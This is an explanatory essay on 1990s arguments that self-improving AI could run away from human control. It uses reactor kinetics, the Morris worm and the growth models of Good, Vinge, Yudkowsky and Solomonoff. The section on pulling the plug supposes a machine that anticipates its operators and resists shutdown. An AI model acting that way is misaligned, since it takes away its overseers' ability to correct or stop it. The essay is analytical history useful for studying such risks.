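# Artificial intelligence as a runaway technology: the 1990s arguments about self-improvement, loss of control and pulling the plug

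## What makes a technology a runaway technology?

A runaway technology keeps growing or acting after people have lost the ordinary means of steering it. In the 1990s a small group of writers argued that artificial intelligence could become one. Their best-known text is a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. They argued, roughly, that a machine able to improve its own design would get better at improving it, would soon move faster than people could follow, and might by then be impossible to switch off. This argument combines three claims that these writers often failed to separate. Someone can accept that self-improvement accelerates but doubt that people lose control as a result, or accept both and still think that a power switch will do.

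A much shorter text from the same years goes straight to the power switch. On 3 October 1994 Cosma Shalizi, later a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, put a collection of notebooks online, and one entry was *Potentially Runaway Technologies* (1994). It consists of one paragraph of questions and one line of examples. In *Frequently Asked Questions about the Notebooks* Shalizi warns that many entries are "little more than placeholders", and this one never grew: its last update dates from the day the collection went online. (The entry bears no signature. The collection's index page, *Notebooks*, carries the name "Cosma", and Equitable Growth's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”* supplies the surname for another text on the same site.)

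### Strong and weak runaway

Shalizi calls pulling the plug the crudest form of human control, and he counts destroying the machines with nuclear weapons as a way of doing it. He asks whether any technology could escape even that, and he asks about the weaker case in which pulling the plug is the only control left. He also asks what such technologies have in common, if anything, how people regulate them and how people ought to. He doesn't argue for an answer to any of these questions.

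His candidates are nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), directed evolution (breeding molecules or organisms through repeated variation and selection), artificial intelligence, nuclear power, intelligence augmentation (using technology to raise human mental ability), and "Darwin machines", a term he doesn't define.

A technology is a *weak* runaway if pulling the plug still works but nothing gentler does, and a *strong* runaway if even pulling the plug fails. "Pulling the plug" here covers cutting a system's power, deleting it or destroying its hardware. A car with a jammed accelerator and dead steering, for example, is a weak runaway if turning the key still stops the engine and a strong one if it doesn't.

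Weak runaway is already a bad position, because the only control left is to shut the technology off completely. Without a way to steer or slow it, people can't make small corrections early, when mistakes do little harm. They have to choose between letting the technology continue and giving up everything it does for them, and they will be tempted to wait. If that one remaining control fails, the weak runaway becomes a strong one.

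### The growth factor

A partial answer to Shalizi's question about common features is a number, here called the growth factor, *k*. It is the average number of new units that each unit produces before it is gone. In a reactor, the units are neutrons. For a program that copies itself, they are copies, and for a machine that redesigns itself, they would be improvements, each making further improvements possible.

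The process dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. Small departures from 1 have large effects because the factor applies again in every generation. A process that starts with 100 units has less than one left after 50 generations if *k* is 0.9, and more than 11,000 if *k* is 1.1.

People had applied this threshold to machines long before the 1990s. Turing (1950) compared the mind with an atomic pile, or nuclear reactor. An idea that enters a "subcritical" mind prompts less than one idea in reply, and the disturbance fades, whereas in a "supercritical" mind it may grow into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but he offered the comparison as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not as a convincing argument. John von Neumann, another founder of computing, came closer to the later debate. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog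 2012) reprints a 1949 passage in which he described a critical size for machines that build machines. Machines below that size can only build simpler ones, but above it the building "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself. The statistician I. J. Good and then Vinge applied the same idea to intelligence.

### What a reactor shows about speed

Whether a technology runs away depends on how long a generation takes, as well as on having a growth factor above 1. Yeast in dough and savings accounts both have growth factors above 1, but neither is a runaway. Nuclear power is the case on Shalizi's list where engineers can give figures for the generation time.

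If *k* is close to 1 and a generation lasts *τ* seconds, the number of units after *t* seconds is

$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{(k-1)t/\tau}$$

where $N_0$ is the number at the start. The quantity $\tau/(k-1)$ is the *period*, the time in which the process grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72.

Suppose that *k* is 1.001, so that a thousand neutrons in one generation become 1,001 in the next, and that a generation lasts 0.0001 seconds. Ten thousand generations then fit into a second, the exponent is 10, and the reactor's power rises about 22,000-fold in that second. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV* (2018), a set of lecture slides from Brigham Young University, gives the figure as 22,027 and describes the rise as far too rapid to control. In teaching material from BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency, the same calculation turns 1 megawatt into 22,000 megawatts in one second. A real core would destroy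 itself before reaching that power.

Working reactors do not do this, because a few of their neutrons are released late. Most neutrons, called *prompt* neutrons, leave the nucleus at the moment it splits. Somewhat under 1%, called *delayed* neutrons, come from the fragments, which go on decaying for seconds afterwards. Course notes on the nuclear-engineering site nuceng.ca (2004) put 99.3% of the neutrons at 0.001 seconds and 0.7% at 12.5 seconds, which averages to roughly 0.1 seconds per generation. The delayed neutrons dominate this average because they take so much longer to appear. At 0.1 seconds per generation, the same *k* of 1.001 gives a rise of about 1% in a second.

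In the table, *k* stays at 1.001 and only the length of a generation changes. The second row uses the BYU slides' value for uranium-235 without delayed neutrons, and the third uses their value with delayed neutrons.

| Average time per generation | Period | Time to double | Power after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 s | 0.1 s | 0.07 s | about 22,000 times |
| 0.00021 s | 0.21 s | 0.15 s | 117 times |
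| 0.083 s | 83 s | 58 s | 1.012 times |
| 0.1 s | 100 s | 69 s | 1.010 times |

The 1% figure is too low for the first second because it treats all neutrons as if they shared one average lifetime. When an operator raises *k*, the prompt neutrons respond almost at once, while the supply of delayed ones still reflects the lower power of some seconds earlier. Power therefore makes a small immediate rise before the slow climb, which the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) calls the prompt jump. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give the jump as a factor of β/(β − ρ), where β is the delayed share of the neutrons and ρ is approximately the excess of *k* over 1. With β at 0.0065 and ρ at 0.001, power jumps by about 18% within a fraction of a second and then climbs by a percent or so each second. The rise in a real reactor's first second is therefore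 closer to 20% than 1%, but this is still so small next to a factor of 22,000 that the argument is unaffected.

When *k* is 1.001 overall, the prompt neutrons alone have a growth factor of about 0.995 and would die out, so growth has to wait for the delayed neutrons. *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006) describes power reactors as working in this range, below 1 on prompt neutrons and above 1 only with the delayed ones added. If *k* exceeds 1 by more than the delayed neutrons' share, the prompt neutrons sustain the growth alone and the period falls to a fraction of a second. A reactor past this second threshold is *prompt critical*. This kind of rise made the Chernobyl core explode, according to further notes on nuceng.ca (2004).

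Even prompt criticality need not end in disaster. According to training material from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately cause it to produce short pulses of power, which specially designed fuel makes possible. The fuel loses reactivity as it heats, which brings *k* back below 1 and ends the pulse. A growth factor can change as the process runs, so a forecast that holds it constant may be badly wrong in either direction.

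Pulling the plug works if it takes effect faster than the growth, counting the time people need to notice the trouble and decide what to do. Suppose that takes two seconds in all, with the same operators, control rods and switch in two reactors. If the first has a period of 100 seconds, its power has risen by 2% when the shutdown takes hold. If the second has a period of 0.1 seconds, its power would have risen by a factor of nearly 500 million, so the reactor would already be destroyed.

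Shutting down a reactor also takes time. In one exercise in the BYU slides, students calculate how long a reactor's power takes to fall to a ten-thousandth of its initial level after all the control rods go in, assuming the power decays with a period of 80 seconds. The answer is about 737 seconds, or a little over twelve minutes.

Applied to AI, the comparison with a reactor raises the question of how much of the loop in which machines might improve machines can run without waiting for anything slow. Building a chip factory, running a long experiment and getting human approval would all slow the loop, as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain reaction. A loop that needs such steps can grow and still leave people time to act.

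The reactor analogy does not supply any numbers for AI. Physicists can measure *k* in a reactor and calculate it in advance. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, the text of a conference talk, recalls that physicists at Los Alamos calculated beforehand whether the first atomic explosion could set off something far larger, and that they could trust the result because the laws involved were simple and fairly well understood. Nobody in the 1990s had such laws for research done by machines. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares the risk from AI with that from nuclear technology and is encouraged that disruptive technologies have eventually become governable through new norms and institutions. That may be right in general, but with reactors the institutions were also lucky. Delayed neutrons, which no engineer put there, gave them minutes where they might have had milliseconds,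 and it would be rash to count on similar luck with other technologies.

### The Morris worm

Software had already produced a small example of runaway technology. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a *worm* as a program that runs independently and can pass full working versions of itself to other machines. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto had built useful worms around 1980 to spread computing work over a network. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), which describes those experiments, opens with a passage of fiction in which a character boasts that his worm "can't be killed" as long as the network exists. The fictional worm is a case of strong runaway, except that people could still stop it by shutting down the whole network.

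On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm into the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit appeals court upheld his conviction, describes the design clearly. Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security with a worm that would spread widely but use too little computing time to be noticed. The worm therefore checked each computer for an existing copy before installing another.

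Morris foresaw that programmers could protect a machine by making it falsely report that it already had a copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He also expected ordinary shutdowns, which came every week or two, to clear the copies that piled up.

We can calculate *k* from that rule. On a network where most vulnerable machines already carry the worm, one attempt in seven leaves a new copy. The number of copies therefore grows if each makes, on average, more than seven attempts before a shutdown kills it, and shrinks if each makes fewer. The worm had no intelligence and never improved, but because Morris underestimated the number of attempts, its copies multiplied until machines crashed or froze.

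He could not call the worm back either. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection. The network route was clogged, so the message got through too late to help. *A Tour of the Worm*, an hour-by-hour chronology, records that Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning at 00:34 on 3 November, within hours of the release.

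Shutting down a computer killed the copies of the worm running on it, but neighbouring machines on the network quickly reinfected it. At the University of Utah, an administrator named Forys shut down the department's main machine at 22:49 on the first evening. By 23:21, according to *A Tour of the Worm*, reinfection had driven its load higher than before, although he was killing worms continuously. Other sites disconnected from the Internet altogether. That protected them, but Spafford reports that it also slowed the spread of countermeasures, the first set of which a group at Berkeley had ready by five in the morning.

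By nine that evening programmers at Purdue had found a simple way to stop the program, and Berkeley had published corrections for all the flaws it used. The worm had reached thousands of machines, and the court estimated that dealing with it cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. It was thus a runaway for about a day. It fits awkwardly into Shalizi's scheme, in which pulling the plug is the last control to be lost. Unplugging machines was nearly useless unless everyone did it together, and a more precise control, the software patch, finally stopped the worm.

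### AI and its prophets in the 1990s

No AI system of the 1990s could do anything comparable on its own. The programs of the time were good only at very narrow tasks. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM, learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in May 1997. Other programs read handwritten digits on cheques or took dictation, with errors. None of them could hold an ordinary conversation or take up an unrelated task unless people rebuilt it. Deep Blue's engineers improved its design without any help from the program. If *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads a machine to make by itself, then *k* was close to zero for the AI of the 1990s. The writers who worried about a runaway were arguing from principle about machines that did not exist.

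They were also a mixed group. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian, several novelists, Good and Shalizi. Thirteen sent comments and Vinge replied. A two-week open discussion followed in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people with high hopes of future technology. Much of the decade's thinking on the subject took place there. The list had started in 1991, and lukeprog notes that its subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so the public record of these arguments has gaps.

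Shalizi himself later took a deflationary view. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), which he introduces as a "semi-crank pet notion", argues that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. As evidence, he points to unpredictable technological growth, the upheaval of human life, and vast, impersonal markets and bureaucracies that expanded relentlessly. The essay is partly a joke, but it is a problem for any definition of runaway based on speed alone. Markets grew slowly enough that people had decades to stop them, but they mostly did not, partly because by then they depended on markets for their livelihoods.

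### Three questions about the plug

Speed is only one reason a shutdown can fail. Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, both remarked on switching machines off well before anyone wrote about a singularity. The possible failures can be grouped under three questions.

One test of a runaway technology is whether people can reach the means of shutting it down. A reactor can be shut down with a set of rods in a known place, but the worm was running on thousands of machines with thousands of owners, and unplugging one of them helped for only about half an hour.

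People who can shut a system down may not be willing to. Administrators who disconnected their sites to keep out the 1988 Internet worm also lost electronic mail and news of a cure. They could tolerate that for a day or two, but the more people rely on a system, the more they lose by disconnecting it.

Runaway technologies also differ in whether they resist being stopped. Neutrons do not resist control rods, but Morris's worm did resist in a small way, because he had built in the one-in-seven rule to defeat programmers who tried to keep it out. That resistance was fixed in advance and was overcome in a day. A machine that could work out what its operators were about to do would not need anyone to write a rule for it to resist them.

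## How was self-improvement supposed to run away?

The argument for a runaway AI starts with a machine that can do its designers' work. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument the form that later writers have mostly repeated. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

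Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build this machine within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most writers now call the process he had in mind *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to make its next improvement.

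Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 1% better, the next gain is 0.1%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, as Good's argument requires, but the total gain is only about 11%. The growth factor *k* is 0.1 here, and the process dies out, as a chain reaction does when *k* is below 1. An explosion also requires each improvement to lead to at least as much further improvement, and Good's definition doesn't guarantee that.

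Good (1962) had already described the steps more concretely in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected an "explosive development in science" from then on, meaning scientific progress far faster than ever before.

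Good saw two things that might stop this. A selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, perhaps by growing larger. There might also be a ceiling on machine intelligence, though he thought it "odds on" that there wasn't. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### Vinge's case for acceleration

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage and thought it captured the essence of the runaway, but his own subject was broader than machines that design machines. He used *singularity* to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes existing models of the future fail, and he listed four routes to it. Computers might "wake up" as superhuman minds. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted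 as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge grouped the networks and the close interfaces together as *intelligence amplification*. He thought this a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. But the case for acceleration is much stronger for machines than for people. Software can go through a round of changes in an afternoon, while biologists who produced a cleverer generation of children would have to wait some twenty years before those children could work on the next one.

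Vinge explained why progress would speed up by comparing it with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests variations by letting them succeed or fail in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that computers running such simulations at much higher speed would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He said the change would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

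The comparison is a good reason to expect a jump in speed but a weaker reason to expect a runaway. A runaway requires the faster thinker to soon produce a still faster one, and human beings outpaced natural selection without redesigning their brains. Vinge addressed this step in one sentence, saying he saw no reason why progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. That puts the burden of proof on doubters without explaining how it would happen. His phrase also combines the claim that the process is exponential with the claim that it is beyond control, though a process can be exponential and still be controlled.

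Five years later, in the 1998 discussion on the Extropians list, Vinge reduced his position to two more cautious claims, neither about speed: that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of technical progress, and that the advances it produced would be qualitatively harder to understand than past ones. Hanson complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions on the subject but would not elaborate on or defend them.

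### Dates from hardware

Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been making the same promise about AI for thirty years, so he gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The abstract of *The Singularity* (1993), the version for a NASA-sponsored symposium, adds that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

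The best-known forecast of this kind came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated how much computing the human brain does and when machines would match it. According to Vinge, most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

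That disagreement matters less than it seems to, because exponential growth produces large gains quickly. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in about 20 years and ten-billionfold in about 66. The assumed doubling time matters just as much, since with a doubling every four years the same gains take about 40 and 133 years.

Vinge expected self-aware machines to arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain, because the software would need many false starts. If he was wrong, he wrote, engineers would fail to automate the design work that further hardware required, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. So in his view, even the ordinary progress on which he based his dates depended on machines taking over more of the design work.

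### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of greater-than-human intelligence. A *weakly superhuman* mind is a faster version of a human mind. At a million times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. A *strongly superhuman* mind is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living through a thousand years as a dog. He found strong superhumanity hard to describe but thought it was the better guide to what would follow the singularity.

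The weak form is much easier to reason about for self-improvement. If a machine does what a human engineer does, only faster, people can estimate its output from what human engineers produce. They can't make that estimate for a mind that is better in kind, so forecasts about one have to rely on analogies with dogs, chimpanzees or goldfish.

Writers also disagreed about how long AI would take to go from human-level to far greater ability. In a *hard takeoff* this takes hours to months, and in a *soft takeoff* it takes years to decades. Vinge (2005) estimated that a hard takeoff would take only a few days or even hours. He thought a soft one might give people time to plan and to build goodwill with the new entities.

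On 15 September 1998 Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood for the Extropians list, noting that it was "really foolish" to bet and stamping his forecast with the time to the second:

1. a very hard takeoff through fine-grained distribution, meaning networks of very many small processors;
2. no singularity at all, because programmers never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
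3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as one large organism, which Vinge thought would probably have a very gentle takeoff.

The leading advocate of the singularity thus considered its complete failure more likely than all but one of the ways it might happen. He also seems to have been unsure how fast it would be. In 1998 his distributed network headed the list as a *very hard* takeoff, but in his 2005 notes he used a distributed network as an example of a soft one. He gave no calculation either time.

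### Two years, one year, six months

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on self-improving AI, offered the simplest calculation in an essay he announced in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He started from the rule of thumb that computer speed doubles every two years, and observed that the human researchers who produce this doubling work at a constant speed. He then asked what would happen if the researchers were themselves computers.

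Suppose that computers reach human equivalence and take over the research. They double their speed after two years. The next doubling needs another two years of work, but the researchers now think twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on. The periods add up to a finite total:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

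After four years the computers would be infinitely fast.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

Each doubling takes two years in the machines' own time, so the twentieth comes after forty years of research. The explosion appears only in human time. The model therefore works only if each doubling takes the same amount of work indefinitely, however fast the computers already are. Every other step in making a computer must also speed up along with the thinking. For the twentieth doubling, someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes of human time.

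Eugene Leitl, another contributor to the list, disputed even the starting rule, Yudkowsky's claim about doubling. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Leitl, 1996), he answered it with "Not true" and pointed out that the speed at which machines could move data in and out of memory was hardly rising. He expected progress to come in jumps with long waits between them.

The essay's dates also changed. In the version Hanson quoted in 1998, computers reached human equivalence in about 2035 at the old rate of progress. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reprinted the opening lines of a later version, which put this in 2021. Both versions have the same four-year countdown. Only its estimated start depends on the brain's computing power, so we can learn little about the feedback from a wrong date.

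### The growth equation

Yudkowsky's model is one case of a more general equation. Let *I* stand for a system's ability, however measured, and suppose that ability grows at a rate that depends on how much of it there already is:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{\,p}$$

The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly present ability feeds back into further growth.

If *p* equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *p* is below 1, ability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and ability becomes infinite at a definite time. Starting from an ability of $I_0$, that time is

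$$T = \frac{1}{c\,(p-1)\,I_0^{\,p-1}}$$

In Yudkowsky's model, *p* is 2. One factor of *I* comes from research multiplying the existing speed instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If human researchers worked at a constant pace, that factor alone would give ordinary exponential growth. The other factor comes from the researchers now working *I* times faster.

The table starts each process at an ability of 1 and sets *c* so that the exponential case doubles every two years.

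| *p* | First doubling | Second | Third | Time to reach 1,024 times | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 3.4 years | 4.8 years | 179 years | never |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 1.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.7 years | 14 years | 29 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

(With *p* at 2 the infinity comes after 2.9 years instead of 4 because the equation lets the researchers speed up continuously. In Yudkowsky's version they have to wait for each doubling to finish.)

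The rows for 1 and 1.1 show how hard it would be to recognise a runaway early. After three doublings they differ by about seven months, too little to detect in real data on something as vague as ability. Yet only the 1.1 row ever reaches infinity, and it does so within three decades.

Knowing *p* would not be enough to determine whether people could keep control, either. A process with *p* at 2 and *c* a hundred times smaller would take almost three centuries to blow up, leaving people plenty of time to respond. With *p* at 0.5 and a large *c*, a system might surpass human ability in a week and slow down only afterwards. Infinity is a mathematical marker, and no physical process reaches it. In his 2005 notes, Vinge also says that a singularity need not involve anything becoming infinite.

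### Solomonoff's model with a budget

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, had published a fuller model eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, treated the machines as additional computer scientists that someone has to pay for. Let *n* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Then

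$$\frac{dn}{dt} = R\,x, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = A\,n$$

In words, the community grows as fast as spending *R* can buy machines, and the price of computing falls in proportion to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size makes computing twice as cheap every four years. An *R* of 1 means that a year's spending, at starting prices, buys machines equal to the entire human community. Together the two equations give

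$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{A\,(n^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Once *n* is large, the squared term dominates and the growth has the same form as Yudkowsky's, with *p* equal to 2. The community becomes infinite after 4.62 years if *R* is 1, 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21.51 years if *R* is 0.01. (Solving the equation again gives slightly shorter times, about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) A hundredfold cut in the budget makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices make up for most of the cut.

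In 1985 Solomonoff estimated that the hardware for one human-equivalent machine would cost roughly $10 million. Ten thousand of them, about the number of computer scientists by his count, would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to an *R* of 0.1 and leads to the infinity in about eleven years. Someone would first have to find a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to fifty years. The essay's transcriber adds up the stages and gets a date between 2022 and 2076.

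He cautioned that when an infinity turns up in science, it usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. The doubtful assumption in his own equations was that the price of computing would keep falling steadily. That fall had so far needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. He still thought the scientific community would probably grow a hundredfold within the eleven years. To convey what that would be like, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

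Solomonoff and Yudkowsky both assume that twice as much research effort produces each doubling in half the time. The whole result depends on this assumption, but Hanson objected in 1998 that it had not held when people did the research.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, answered Hanson by giving up the model as a forecast. He wrote that he had meant it as an introduction to positive feedback and "not a technical argument in favor of it". He acknowledged that nothing justified letting the doublings continue forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers.

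He still defended it as a "least-case argument". He argued that the human pace is no longer a guide once machines can affect the pace of progress, and that the model leaves out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in the quality of thought. The general point is sound, but endless doublings are too generous an assumption for a minimum. If the doublings stop after the third, the result is a computer eight times faster.

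In place of the model, Yudkowsky offered a mechanism called the *seed AI*, a term he claimed to have invented. *Re: seed AI* (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described it as initially "dumber than human" but able to redesign itself, then use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, explained the loop with three quantities. *Power* is the computing hardware available to the program, *efficiency* is how much intelligence the program gets out of that hardware, and *intelligence* is what the program uses to improve its own efficiency. If a program that uses all of a computer's processing capacity finds a way to do the same thinking with half of it, it can use the other half for wider and deeper searches. Those searches may find further savings,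 which would free more capacity.

A seed AI avoids the most obvious objection to the 1996 model, that each doubling needs new chips. It can begin on the hardware it already has, and each improvement takes only as long as rewriting and testing a program. Its first gains therefore don't have to wait for a chip factory, which would slow self-improvement much as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain reaction. Later, once it is intelligent enough to design better circuits or manufacturing methods, computing power becomes part of the feedback loop too.

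Whether the loop takes off depends on how large a further gain each gain in intelligence produces. When the next gain is much smaller than the last, the AI has reached what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck, and it stays there until people help or it gets more hardware. When each gain leads to one at least as large, the AI has passed the "Transcend Point". The ratio of each gain to the last is the growth factor *k* again, and the threshold is 1. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck below human level, when it could tune its own code but not yet understand its overall architecture, and then to rapidly surpass human ability.

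Yudkowsky gave a reason for expecting abrupt self-improvement in another September 1998 posting, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*. He argued that an added increment of intelligence either yields enough efficiency to sustain the reaction or doesn't, so the path should consist of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". But growth above the threshold isn't necessarily fast. A nuclear reactor with a *k* of 1.001 is past its threshold, but with delayed neutrons its power rises by only about 1% a second. Yudkowsky allowed that if the AI were slow enough, people might watch the snap "in slow motion", which would amount to a soft takeoff.

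Yudkowsky was replying to the philosopher Max More, who accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead straight to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky considered this the best objection anyone had raised, and he strengthened it by adding that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so perhaps every mind hits a bottleneck at that level.

Yudkowsky answered that human brains are no test of the self-improvement loop, because people do not wire their own brains. Genes and unconscious growth processes do that, and becoming cleverer does not make a person better at it. He also argued that a human-level AI could do things no human can. He imagined Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue built into his mind, able to wonder about a move and have a million positions checked in a fraction of a second. An AI might perceive program code as directly as people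 perceive shapes. This is a fair reason not to treat the human level as a natural ceiling, but it doesn't show that the next bottleneck lies far above it. Yudkowsky conceded this and said several times that More could be right.

He had no measured value for any part of the loop. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, argued that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, and that debate needed a specific design with assumptions people could challenge. His own design was about half written when he posted it in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), and nobody had built it. He still thought that, with computing power equal to a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and he expected the singularity between one hour and one year later.

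### The premises

For self-improvement to run away as these writers described, all of the following have to be true:

- **People can build the first machine.** It must be good enough at designing machines, or at rewriting itself, to begin the loop. Good asked for more ability than any human being has. Yudkowsky asked for much less, provided the machine understands its own code.
- **The machine's ability sets the pace.** If each round still has to wait for something slow, faster thinking shortens only part of it. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post, Yudkowsky asks how much faster chips would improve if someone gave Intel's engineers computers from ten years ahead, and admits that he can't answer.
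- **Gains do not shrink from round to round.** Each improvement must lead to at least as much further improvement, which means a *k* of 1 or more. For the doublings themselves to get shorter, as in the models of Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, *p* must also be above 1.
- **The process continues far beyond human level.** A loop that starts well and stops at twice the ability of a good engineer would be valuable, but it would not be an explosion.
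- **The rounds are short by human standards.** A process can satisfy every other premise and still take a century, and then it is a soft takeoff that people have time to steer.

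## Does each improvement make the next one harder?

In the runaway models of Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, the difficulty of research stays constant, so the twentieth doubling of computer speed takes no more work than the first. Robin Hanson challenged this assumption in his 1998 critique of Vinge. He described an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If the task never gets harder, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, and if the remaining ones become harder quickly enough, the engineer's progress slows down instead.

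Hanson gave several examples. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls, even though students also learn how to learn. Factory workers improve quickly when they are new and slowly afterwards. Average IQ scores rose a lot during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. His best example was the computer industry, where computers had helped engineers design chips for decades, yet the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, known as Moore's law, had not sped up. Hanson argued that the design work got harder as the engineers got better at it.

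He also denied that greater intelligence must make an economy grow faster. If people can suddenly do certain calculations in half the time, some kinds of production become cheaper and output jumps once. Growth may then continue at the old rate from a higher level.

Hal Finney, a contributor to the Extropians list, replied that computers might still do too small a share of the world's thinking to have a visible effect. If computing power grew to thousands and then billions of times that of human brains combined, humanity's problem-solving ability might rise by a similar factor. Hanson answered that even an economy dominated by computers would double only about every two years if they kept improving at their current rate.

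Damien Sullivan, also on the list, found a different fault in Yudkowsky's model. Engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next, and he doubted they could have kept up the pace without doing so. The two-year doubling that Yudkowsky credited to "constant, unenhanced minds" therefore included some feedback from the start. Sullivan saw no reason for this feedback to make growth explosive instead of merely exponential.

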